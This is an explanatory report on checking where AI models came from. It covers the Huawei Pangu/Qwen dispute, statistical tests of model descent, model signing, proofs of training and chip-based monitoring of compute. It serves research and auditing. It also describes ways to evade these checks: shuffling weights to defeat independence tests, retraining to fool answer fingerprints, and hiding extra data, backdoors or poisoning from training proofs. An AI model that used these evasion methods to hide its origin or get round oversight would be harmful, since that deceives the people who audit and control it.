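Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is also less permanent than a test may suggest. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They recovered 76.92% of its original performance on the biology test and 38.61% on the cybersecurity test by intervening in its internal activity, without retraining it. The earlier test correctly measured what the model would answer, but this was a poor guide to what someone with the weights could extract.

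A test report should therefore record the standing instructions used during the test, and fine-tuning should be among the changes that invalidate its result. But repeating every test after every small adjustment would discourage useful work. A reasonable compromise might be to run a quick check across many subjects each time, and to repeat the full tests if that check reveals a problem or if the new training data came from another model.

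Who should run these tests depends on how the recipient gets access to the model. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the owner already has the tests and can run them before switching on the altered copy. A recipient that has the weights may alter them without telling anyone. It may also lack the more sensitive tests, since developers have good reasons not to share detailed questions about biological weapons. The handover contract could require the recipient to send the altered model back for testing, though a recipient that trained it on confidential data might refuse.

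### Test models and real handovers

Researchers planted nearly all the faults in these experiments. The known problems in the real cases were more ordinary, such as the dataset missing from the training of early Claude Opus 4 snapshots. The published accounts of Microsoft's early GPT-4 and Mistral's leaked prototype do not mention a backdoor or a trait inherited through another model's output. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-hidden backdoor would not show up in ordinary use, and few recipients are likely to have looked for one.

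Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to released models. They compared versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama with their base models, ran a million conversations through each, and looked at which conversations gave the most extreme readings. The results pointed to topics that fine-tuning had apparently emphasised, including emoji, Chinese political essays and instructions for Midjourney, an image generator. They then checked some of these topics. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

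None of this is dangerous, but it shows that a recipient with both sets of weights can learn things about a real model's training that its maker never documented. OLMo allows a stricter check because its fine-tuning data is public. That data did contain the Midjourney material, in only about 0.1% of the examples. But political material made up between 1.7% and 3.7%, depending on the dataset, and the method found no sign of it. Zhong and Raghunathan think the political material may not have changed the model's behaviour much. A recipient could therefore use the method to catch a supplier leaving something out, but not to confirm that the supplier's account of the training data is complete.

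## The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model and the tests of descent

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model that it said it had trained from scratch. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, which Alibaba had released in 2024. Huawei denied the claim.

If HonestAGI is right, Pangu Pro MoE is an undeclared model, because Huawei gave a false account of its origin. A customer checking it for inherited faults would not have known to start with Qwen's. The dispute also shows that a model's descent is hard to establish from the outside, even when both sets of weights are public.

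### The accusation and the reply

HonestAGI posted its analysis on GitHub on 4 July. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The accompanying paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six authors but no university or company. The GitHub page later disappeared, but an archived copy survived.

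Qwen 2.5 14B is a dense model, which uses all of its 14 billion weights for every word. Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights and is a mixture of experts, meaning that its layers contain many parallel sub-networks ("experts") and use only some of them at a time. HonestAGI theorized that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen. In upcycling, a developer copies the ordinary sub-network in each layer several times to make the experts, then trains the enlarged model further. The developer can keep the old model's attention weights, which determine how the words in a passage affect one another.

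HonestAGI also pointed to copyright notices naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that some basic components drew on code from other open models. It said it had "strictly adhered to open-source license requirements" and clearly marked the copyright notices (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab also denied making the model by further training another company's model.

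Huawei's explanation of the notices is plausible, because a company can reuse the code that runs a model while training new weights. Critics had previously accused another Chinese developer, 01.AI, of borrowing the architecture of Meta's LLaMA, which is also different from taking the weights. The notices would look the same whether Huawei had used only Qwen's code or its weights too, so they do little to show which it did.

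An anonymous author who claimed to belong to the Pangu team then published a separate account on GitHub, alleging that people inside Huawei had reused other developers' models without declaring it and presented the results as the company's own work. A genuine insider could know things that no analysis of weights can reveal, such as who chose the starting model and what managers knew. But the author's identity is unconfirmed, and outsiders cannot check what happened inside the company. Huawei's denial of 5 July concerned Pangu Pro MoE, so it does not by itself answer the wider allegations about the company's other models.

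Huawei had a commercial reason to say that it had trained Pangu from scratch, because it presents the model as evidence that its Ascend chips can compete with Nvidia's. Yoon and colleagues speculate about this motive at length and write that the main contributors were probably aware of misconduct. Their measurements can't support that claim about the contributors, because even perfect proof of descent would not show which employees knew about it.

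### How the fingerprint works

The method is simple enough for anyone with the weights to repeat:

1. Take one of the four tables of attention weights in a layer and calculate the standard deviation of its numbers, which measures how widely they are spread. A table with millions of numbers is now a single number.
2. Do the same for that table in every layer. A model with 48 layers gives a sequence of 48 numbers.
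3. Normalise the sequence by subtracting its average from each number and dividing by the standard deviation of the sequence itself.
4. Calculate the correlation with the same sequence from another model. A correlation of 1 means that the two normalised sequences are identical, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

If one model has more layers than the other, the method stretches the shorter sequence by filling in values between its points.

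Suppose the spreads in one five-layer model are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and those in another are 10, 30, 20, 40 and 50. Normalising removes the tenfold difference in size but keeps the pattern across layers, and the correlation between the two models is 0.9. Multiplying every weight by the same factor would therefore not hide a model from this method.

For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlations for the four attention tables were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973. News reports quoted their average, 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared 12 models in total and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

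They also checked some models with a known history. One that Nvidia had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B had curves almost identical to the original's. Two models fine-tuned from Qwen 2.5 7B also matched their base. The most relevant was a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba itself had upcycled from the dense Qwen 1.8B. Its attention patterns remained very similar to those of the dense model.

### How much the 0.927 proves

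According to Zhang, some commenters objected that the standard deviation is not enough to establish that two models are similar. They have a point, because countless different tables of numbers have the same standard deviation. The method discards nearly all the information in the weights, including their positions.

Correlation can also exaggerate the similarity between sequences that follow a common trend. The invented five-layer models above have a correlation of 0.9, although they have little in common except that their spreads mostly rise with depth. Real models have more layers and less regular curves, so a close match is less likely to occur by chance. But neighbouring layers often have similar spreads, so 48 layers may provide much less evidence than 48 independent measurements would.

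More seriously, Yoon and colleagues give no score above which they would call two models related, and no estimate of how often unrelated models would exceed it. Twelve models make 66 pairs. Even if none of the other 65 pairs reached 0.927, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit of about 3/65, or nearly 5%, on the false-alarm rate. That limit is itself uncertain because each model appears in many pairs.

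The scores of nearly 0.9 within the Qwen family also make Pangu's score harder to interpret. If some of those models began from separate random weights, a shared design and training recipe can produce a score close to Pangu's. But many of Alibaba's own models scored much lower against each other, so it would be surprising if a model Huawei trained separately matched one of them so closely.

Another comparison supports HonestAGI. The sub-networks outside the attention component also had very similar patterns in Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, while two of Alibaba's own models differed substantially. Yoon and colleagues say such a match is extremely unlikely to arise independently, but they do not calculate the probability.

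They also cite Pangu as proof that the fingerprint can survive training on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the amount given in Huawei's documentation. This argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu descends from Qwen.

The fingerprint is a good reason to ask Huawei for its training records. It remains unproven that the company started from Qwen's weights.

### An exact test of independence

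Five months before the dispute, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) described a test with a provable false-alarm rate. It checks whether two models started from independent random weights, a more precise test than looking for general similarity.

The test relies on the fact that the thousands of small calculating units in each layer of a model are interchangeable. If someone swaps unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, the model still gives the same answers. The random weights at the start of training do not depend on a unit's position, and standard training methods treat every unit alike.

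If one model descends from another, unit 5 in the first will probably resemble unit 5 in the second, because further training changes a unit's weights without moving it to another position. There is no particular reason to expect this resemblance if the two models started independently.

A tester measures how similar the two models' weights are, then randomly shuffles the first model's units and measures again. After 99 shuffles, the tester has 100 scores, including the original. If the models are independent, the original order is as random as the others, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

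The *p*-value is the probability of a ranking at least this high if the models are independent. If *k* of the *T* shuffles score higher than the original, and there are no ties, it is

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*T* + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.01, even for two identical models, because the original would rank first out of 100 by chance once in a hundred times. A *p*-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles, which is impractical when each involves billions of weights.

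Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit with a second version of the test. They pair each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then check whether paired units tend to have the same position in both models. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so a standard formula gives a *p*-value without any shuffling. They then combine the *p*-values from all layers.

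They tried the tests on 21 models with the design of Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the shuffling version gave its lowest possible *p*-value and the second version gave values close to zero. At a threshold of 0.01, a tester would expect to flag one or two of the 141 independent pairs by accident, but the second version's values for related models are so small that the threshold can be far stricter.

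The tests also linked Miqu, the model that leaked from Mistral's customer, to Llama 2 70B, with a *p*-value too small for the computer to store. Mistral's chief executive had already said that Miqu was descended from that model, so the result is a useful check on the method.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and found no sign of a false positive. HonestAGI's fingerprint needs this kind of check, because it shows whether a test can distinguish models that were merely built the same way from those with a common ancestor.

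However, someone can defeat the exact tests by shuffling the units of a copied model after training it, which takes almost no effort and does not change the model's answers. The tests also work only on two models with the same design, so they cannot compare the whole of Pangu with the whole of Qwen.

A more robust version handles both problems. In many models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and shuffling one set changes the model's answers unless the other is shuffled in the same way. The test matches the units of one model to those of the other twice, once with each set of weights. If the models are related, the two matchings agree, whatever order the units are in. Zhu and colleagues have not proved an exact error rate for this version, but its results on the 141 independent pairs of models were spread about as evenly as true *p*-values would be.

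This version could trace which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. An auditor could try it on Pangu by comparing Pangu's individual experts with Qwen's sub-networks.

### Choosing ancestors from a list

HonestAGI suspected a particular parent model. An auditor without a specific suspect can start with a list of candidates and narrow it down. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for doing this using only the models' answers.

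Their method gives the same incomplete sentences to the model under investigation and to every candidate, then measures how much each candidate's continuations differ from those of the model under investigation. One version compares only the next word or piece of a word. The average difference over all the sentences is the candidate's distance from the model under investigation.

The method then checks whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest. It shuffles each sentence's distances among the candidates, which removes any consistent advantage, and records the most extreme result that arises by chance. It repeats this 1,000 times. If at most 5% of the shuffled results are as extreme as the real one, the method moves the closest candidate from the list to the set of likely ancestors.

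The test then repeats with the remaining candidates. If a list of 50 contains a parent and a grandparent, the first round should remove one and the second round the other. No candidate should stand out in the third round, and the method stops.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, at the 5% setting, the final set includes every true ancestor on the list with a probability of at least 95% as the number of sentences grows without limit, so the guarantee is approximate for any finite number. In their experiments with 50 candidates and two true ancestors, the set included both ancestors in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. They used 100,000 sentences, though performance levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000.

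The guarantee protects against missing an ancestor, but much less against falsely naming one. The test flags a candidate that is unusually close, and two unrelated models can be close because they were trained on similar material. With enough sentences, even a small but steady difference between unrelated candidates becomes statistically significant. The sets stayed small, with fewer than four models even when Qiu and colleagues used 100 candidates and a much looser 30% setting. Still, an auditor should treat the set as a list of models to investigate.

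The test can also identify the true parent only if it is on the list of candidates. This limits its use for models passed on in private, because an unreleased snapshot will rarely be available to include. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a high *p*-value as evidence that a model is not derived from any candidate. This would be risky in a legal dispute, since a high value can also mean that the auditor used too few sentences, and it cannot rule out descent from a model that was not on the list.

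### Matching wrong answers

If two students make the same unusual mistakes, it looks as if one copied from the other, whereas shared correct answers may only mean that both studied. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to language models.

The researchers start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge. For each suspected parent model, they look for questions on which it usually chooses the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered. They prefer questions on which the parent is confident in its wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom gives the same one. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The tester then puts each question to the suspected descendant with the options in four different orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the parent's mistakes.

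In one example, the suspected parent was Qwen 2.5 7B. Its fine-tuned descendant agreed with it on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3 1.7B agreed on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options. On 40 questions picked at random, the figures were 32 and 21, so the selected questions distinguished the descendant from the unrelated model much more clearly.

The full test covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including 98 related pairs. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair 96.7% of the time. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of related ones. It did slightly better, at 93.5%, in a separate test that included changes to the models' standing instructions and other settings. This matters for hosted models, whose owners choose those settings.

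A 1% false-alarm rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a company checks 1,000 models and 10 of them descend from its own. At these rates, it would find about nine of the 10 but also flag about 10 of the 990 unrelated models, so more than half of its accusations would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

A developer who expects the test could also evade it by training a copied model to answer differently, since the questions come from a public set. A tester could make this harder by writing new questions and keeping them private.

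### Which model came first

A match between two models does not show which is the parent. Qwen 2.5 14B was released before Pangu Pro MoE, so it did not descend from it, but two models can also match because both descend from an earlier one. Identifying the parent is harder in a collection of fine-tuned models with missing or unreliable records.

In 2026, Ogawa and colleagues described how to reconstruct the order from probabilities. Many models can output the probability they assign to a given text. Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples raises the probability it assigns to them, and if that model is later fine-tuned again, the resulting model usually retains much of the increase.

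Suppose a developer trains a base model on maths to make a parent, then trains the parent on translation to make a child. From parent to child, the average log-probability of the translation examples rises by, say, 0.5, while that of the maths examples stays the same. From child to parent, the average for translation falls by 0.5, and a tester can use this difference to tell which model is the parent.

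The method scores each possible link by taking the largest rise and subtracting the second-largest rise or the largest fall, whichever is bigger. The true link from parent to child scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the reverse link scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If maths training had raised the maths score by 0.6, a direct link from the base model to the child would score only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, because scores changed on two tasks instead of one. An algorithm then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

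Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. This method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when it used the original training examples, compared with about 17% for a random guess in a seven-model tree. It was right 56% of the time when it used similar examples that the models had not been trained on. With those substitute examples, its accuracy fell to 23% in the trees based on the largest model, which had eight billion weights. Naming the base model as every model's parent would have been right 33% of the time.

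The method also needs a lot of prior information. The tester must know all the tasks that the developers used for fine-tuning, and the collection must include every model in the tree. In the main experiments, the tester also knew the base model. A company with good internal records could meet these conditions and use the method to check those records for mistakes, but an outsider investigating an undeclared model usually couldn't meet them.

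### Retraining, merging and distillation

Of the tests described here, Zhu and colleagues' have the best evidence of surviving heavy retraining. They identified a Llama 2 descendant that its developers had trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. If Pangu descends from Qwen, Huawei gave it about 17 times as much further training as that model received. The tests might still detect descent after that much training, but a negative result would not prove independence.

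The robust version also detected a Llama 2 descendant after Zhu and colleagues had replaced its sub-networks and retrained them from scratch, one layer at a time. A thief could go further and replace all of them at once. Researchers have mostly tested the other methods on lighter changes. Qiu and colleagues studied models with at most three billion weights and defined descent in terms of relatively light customisation, while Ogawa and colleagues mainly fine-tuned small adapters.

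Merging creates a different problem because a merged model has several parents. Ogawa and colleagues exclude merged models, which do not fit into a tree where each model has one parent. Qiu and colleagues' method can identify several ancestors, but the pairs of ancestors in its main experiments were successive generations of a single line. Zhu and colleagues identified parts that the hybrid model StripedHyena-Nous 7B shared with Mistral 7B. Identifying shared parts is more useful for investigating a merged model than a single score for the whole model.

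Whether a distilled model counts as a descendant depends on the definition of descent. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a student model that starts from its own random weights and learns from another model's answers is independent. Their test correctly finds no shared starting weights, but a recipient may still want to know which model was the teacher. A test that compares the models' answers might flag the student as a descendant if it imitates its teacher closely enough.

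Stemma's benchmark includes distilled and merged models, but its headline figures combine them with easier cases such as compressed copies. Its distilled models started from the weights of the suspected parent's family and then learned from another model, the teacher. A correct match therefore identifies the model that supplied the weights but may not identify the teacher.

Someone who wants to investigate a model also has to get enough access to it:

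| Method | Access to the suspected parent | Access to the suspected descendant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of attention weights | Weights | Weights | A similarity score with no known error rate |
| Independence test | Weights | Weights | A *p*-value, exact only under certain conditions |
| Model Provenance Set | Answers | Answers | A list of likely ancestors |
| Stemma | Probabilities of the answer options | Answers | The share of matching mistakes |
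| Ogawa and colleagues' method | Probabilities of given texts | Probabilities of given texts | A family tree with directions |

A ministry that bought hosted access to a supposedly original model could therefore use Stemma to compare it with well-known open models without the seller's help. If the result was suspicious, the ministry could ask the seller to let an independent tester examine the weights. This would put fewer copies of the weights at risk than demanding them from every seller at the start.

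### Descent with permission

Even a conclusive test would show only where a model came from. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify a model and sell the result if they keep the required notices. Huawei could therefore have built on Qwen lawfully and said so. If HonestAGI is right, Huawei's claim to have trained the model from scratch is the most serious problem, because customers and people judging Huawei's chips would have relied on that claim. Whether Huawei also broke the licence would depend on which notices it kept.

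In a contrasting case, the programming-tool maker Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without disclosing that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection after outsiders discovered it, so nobody needed a statistical test to establish descent. Both companies said the use of Kimi's weights was licensed, and Moonshot had no complaint about it. Customers had still lacked information they might have wanted when assessing the model.

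Huawei's denial is harder for outsiders to check, because a company that trained its model from scratch cannot easily prove it from the finished model. Its best evidence would be a series of snapshots from the start of training. These should show the weights developing from random numbers, whereas the first snapshot of an upcycled model would already resemble Qwen. Huawei would also have to show that the snapshots were genuine and led to the model it released.

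## Signed records and proofs of training

Investigators tested whether Pangu was derived from another model because nobody outside Huawei had a trustworthy record of how the company made it. A developer can spare the recipients of its model this problem by keeping evidence of how it trains the model, beginning when training starts.

Suppose developer A gives developer B the weights of an unfinished model, and B plans to finish the training itself. A says the model started from random weights, has completed 60,000 of 100,000 planned training steps, and has had no safety training. A could send several kinds of records with the weights, and they differ greatly in how much of A's account they would let B confirm.

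### What a signature covers

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes signing software that hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest. A signs the manifest with a secret key. B then recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

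The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a common format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It supports ordinary key pairs, self-issued certificates, and Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. With Sigstore, B specifies the identity it expects and the provider that vouches for it, as the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. A self-issued certificate is useful only if B has another way to know that it belongs to A.

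If the check succeeds, B knows that the files have not changed since someone who controlled A's key or account signed them. A safety board could also approve a hash. The public accounts of Microsoft's trial in India don't include that kind of exact identifier.

But a signature does not confirm A's account of the training. A could sign a model copied from someone else, or one with a backdoor, and the check would still succeed. Huawei could have signed Pangu whether or not Pangu was built from Qwen. The hash also matches only exact copies, so if B compresses or fine-tunes the model, the new files have hashes with no visible relation to the old ones. B would then have to sign the new version and state what it came from.

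NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In April 2025, Google (2025) described plans to extend signing to datasets, and later to tamper-proof records about each model. In July 2026, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) presented the signing format as a chain of custody for models, datasets and agents' workflows. Signed datasets would help B by committing A to the exact files it claims to have used, but B still could not tell whether A had trained on those files and nothing else.

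### Component lists and declared parents

Software companies already exchange bills of materials, which list a program's components and their licences. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models. SPDX's *AI Profile* requires a conclusion about the licence of every AI package. SPDX also has fields for the training method and its settings, data preparation, known limitations and a safety risk assessment. A could use these fields to tell B that safety training had not begun.

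B would still be relying on A's word. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that both formats record a model's descent without cryptographic verification. Under the draft, which is one author's proposal and not a standard, each stage from the training data to the model's answers would produce a signed statement that refers to the previous one. Signing a component list would make it hard for A to deny later what it had told B, which could matter in a contract dispute, but the list could still be false.

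Hugging Face has a simpler record, a "base model" field where developers who upload a fine-tuned model can name its parent. Anyone can follow these links to draw a family tree. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models. They could count only relations developers had declared, so a model with a concealed parent would look like one with no parent.

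Even when developers declare a parent model, other information often gets lost or changed. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models, and found that 14.98% of the children had a different licence from their parent. Descendants of Google's Gemma with a different licence most often had one without Gemma's restrictions on use. Descendants' model cards, the pages that describe a model, were on average about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

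Estimates of how many models have a card differ. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67.04% of models, whereas *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60% have none. The two studies may have counted different things, since Laufer and colleagues included cards as short as 11 characters. Even by their higher figure, about 600,000 models have no card. The missing cards were concentrated among models with no declared relatives, whose descent would also be hardest for a recipient to check.

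Records of training data are scarcer. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models that had at least one "like" on Hugging Face or were ancestors of such models. They could link only 39,942 of them, or 26%, to an identifiable dataset, even counting datasets listed for a model's ancestors. Among models trained on datasets that came with a full licence text and copyright notice, only 27.59% kept the notice.

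A list can also be formally complete but contain very little information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX lists from the public pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The lists contained all the required fields but little or no information on limitations, safety risks and responsible use. The required fields cover little more than the list's structure and the model's identity, so a recipient who checked only those would learn almost nothing about how the model was trained.

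These figures describe public models, whose developers often don't have to document anything. In a private handover, B can insist on a full record before signing the contract. But if A leaves something out, nobody else is likely to notice.

### Rerunning parts of the training

To confirm A's account, B needs evidence from the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure in which a developer gives a verifier its data, code and settings, along with the model snapshots it saved during training. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but that would take about as much computation as the original, so the paper explores ways to catch a false account by checking small parts of it.

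The first safeguard applies before training starts. A program hashes every item of data, combines these hashes with a short random number that developer A chooses, and hashes the result to produce a seed. Public random-number generators then use the seed to determine the starting weights and the order in which A must use the data. If A later swaps even one item, the seed no longer matches. A also can't start from another developer's model and pass its weights off as random.

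The next check works because a model fits data it has just seen slightly better than other data. The verifier measures the model's error, or loss, on a training item and subtracts it from the average loss on data held out of training. If the average is 3.0 and the loss on the item is 2.8, the item's memorisation score is 0.2. This score should jump at the first snapshot after A claims to have used the item. The verifier can therefore check a snapshot against the claimed data without retraining the model.

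The verifier can also use these scores to limit how much of the declared data A could have skipped. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold so that the scores of 10% of held-out items rise by less than it. Items that A never used should behave like held-out items, so about 10% of them should also fall below the threshold. If only 2% of the declared items do, A can have skipped at most about 20% of them (2% ÷ 10%).

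Finally, the verifier reruns the training for every suspicious segment between snapshots and for a few others chosen at random. The result never matches the reported snapshot exactly because the hardware varies slightly, so the verifier accepts it if the difference is small compared with how far the weights moved during the segment.

The loss and seed checks add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the data. They require four loss calculations per sampled item, each taking about a third as much computation as training on it (4 × 1% × ⅓). Rerunning segments of the training also adds computation. The main experiment had 18 segments, so rerunning one took more than 5% of the original computation. In a run with 1,000 segments, rerunning ten would take 1%.

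Choi and colleagues simulated four ways of cheating:

| What the developer does | How the verifier can notice |
|---|---|
| Joins the beginning of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and later snapshots show no memory of the earlier data |
| Invents snapshots to smooth over such a jump | The invented snapshots do not fit the data supposedly just used |
| Trains on extra, undisclosed data | The weights move unusually far, and a rerun gives a different result |
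| Skips some of the declared data | Too many declared items look like held-out data |

In one test, the researchers added only 5% of data from a different source to a single segment, and the change was still visible. However, they ran these simulations on a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million weights. They also found that the memorisation effect became clearer with size in models with up to a billion weights. This is encouraging but does not replace a test on a leading model.

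The procedure can miss a modest amount of extra data confined to a few segments. Choi and colleagues say that it cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, which are one of the things B, as the recipient, would most want to rule out. A developer might also evade detection by making small direct changes to the weights, or by using a lower learning rate than it reports, so that each training step changes the weights less. Several tricks together might defeat checks that catch each one separately. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and do not claim to prove them secure.

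The exclusion of reinforcement learning is a serious gap for current models. During reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material, so A cannot hash the data in advance. A proof that covered only the earlier stages would have missed the faulty rewards used to train OpenAI's prototype before the Hugging Face break-in.

Erfan and colleagues describe several later tools that try to create trustworthy evidence during training, so that nobody has to rerun the training to check it. AIBoMGen produces a signed list of components with hashes and details of the training environment. Atlas and Laminator use protected hardware to certify parts of a model's history, and AICert links the training settings, dataset hashes and outputs. If B trusts the hardware, these records are much easier to check than a full transcript. However, they could accurately record which dataset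 A used without revealing that it was poisoned.

Confidentiality may be the biggest practical obstacle to the rerun method. The verifier needs A's data, code and weights, all of which A may not want to show to a partner that could become a competitor. An independent verifier could instead run the checks on an isolated cluster and report only whether they succeeded, but it would need hardware that can reproduce the chosen segments.

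### When B continues the run

Developer A calculated its seed from the whole planned dataset. If A meant to use each item once, the model has not yet been trained on about 40% of that data. To check A's part of the run, a verifier would still need hashes of the unused items, though not the items themselves.

If B replaces the remaining data with its own, A's data order no longer applies. Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrives in stages by having the developer calculate a new seed for each dataset and continue training from the current weights. Each dataset has to be large enough that the developer cannot try different seeds until it gets a convenient order.

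The starting weights pose a harder problem, because B begins from A's snapshot rather than from random numbers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit proposes requiring a verifiably random start for every run. Taken literally, this would stop B from finishing A's model. The rules would need an exception for declared continuations that counts the computing used by A and B together.

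If B's first snapshot has the same hash as A's last one, nobody did any unreported training between the two records. Besides the weights, B needs the running averages that common training programs keep from earlier steps. Without them, a verifier could not properly repeat the first segment of B's run. Shavit notes that saved snapshots should include this information.

A would also have to keep its earlier snapshots, which may take up terabytes each, for as long as someone might question the model's history. If A deletes them or goes out of business, a verifier can confirm only B's part. The handover contract should therefore state how long A must keep them, or require A to deposit them with someone else. If B does its safety training with reinforcement learning, the proof will not cover that stage, so B's customers might have good evidence about the first 100,000 steps but have to take B's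 word for how the model was taught to refuse.

### Runs that nobody declared

A proof of training covers only a run that the developer reports. As Shavit notes, a company that publishes hashed records of its large runs has not proved that it didn't train other models. Shavit's proposal for letting governments check on companies and each other therefore starts with the chips used for training.

Software built into each AI chip would copy the weights in its memory and save a hash of the copy. It would do this at random moments so that the owner couldn't predict them and swap in different weights just beforehand. The owner would keep the copies, along with training records that account for every logged hash, including those from small runs. Governments would keep a register of who owns which chips. Inspectors could then pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the logs and look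 for signs of tampering.

They would not have to inspect every chip. If a share *p* of the chips holds evidence of a forbidden run and inspectors pick *k* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 1% of the chips hold evidence, the chance that 300 inspections find some is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 inspections to get back to 95%. The formula treats each pick as independent, but inspectors would not examine the same chip twice, so it slightly understates the chance for an owner with few chips. If ten of an owner's 1,000 chips hold evidence, 300 inspections find some about 97% of the time.

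Some chips used in a run will hold no evidence of it. Shavit assumes that each chip logs its memory at random times, once every ten days on average. The chance that a chip logs at least once in 30 days is then 1 − *e*⁻³, or 95%. A month-long run on 1% of the chips would therefore leave evidence on about 0.95% of all the chips, and 300 inspections would have about a 94% chance of finding some.

Large runs are much easier to catch because they need more chips. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would face if inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. The number was 24,300 for runs the size of GPT-3, but only 60 for runs of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the threshold in the New York and California laws. These guarantees apply only to runs at least twice the stated size, because a log from the first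 half of a forbidden run would look the same as one from a permitted run.

The calculation depends on several demanding assumptions. The register must be complete, but hundreds of thousands of AI chips had been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Inspectors must choose from all of an owner's sites, since a sample from one building is weak evidence about another. They must also be able to detect tampering, because an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections. Even an authentic log is useful only if a verifier can tell whether the training the owner recorded produced those weights. Choi and colleagues made progress on that problem but did not solve it.

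Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish such work from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from monitoring at first, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the owner agreed to have monitored.

Some of the components existed when Shavit wrote. Nvidia had used similar built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, and several major chip designers had agreed to adopt Caliptra, a shared design for establishing that a chip's software is genuine. By 2026, researchers had also built the hardware-backed tools that Erfan and colleagues describe. Those tools help developers that want to document their training, which is easier than catching developers that do not, as Shavit's scheme is meant to do.

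Shavit's scheme would also miss many of the undeclared models a recipient might encounter. It excludes small training runs and the fine-tuning of existing models, and it does not detect copied weights. An inspector looking for huge training runs would be unlikely to catch an engineer who secretly adapts a half-trained snapshot on a spare server.

### Compute accounts inside a company

The engineer's employer is much better placed to notice. A company that runs its own machines can record which account started each job, which chips it used and for how long. An auditor can add up the time and check whether the declared projects needed that much.

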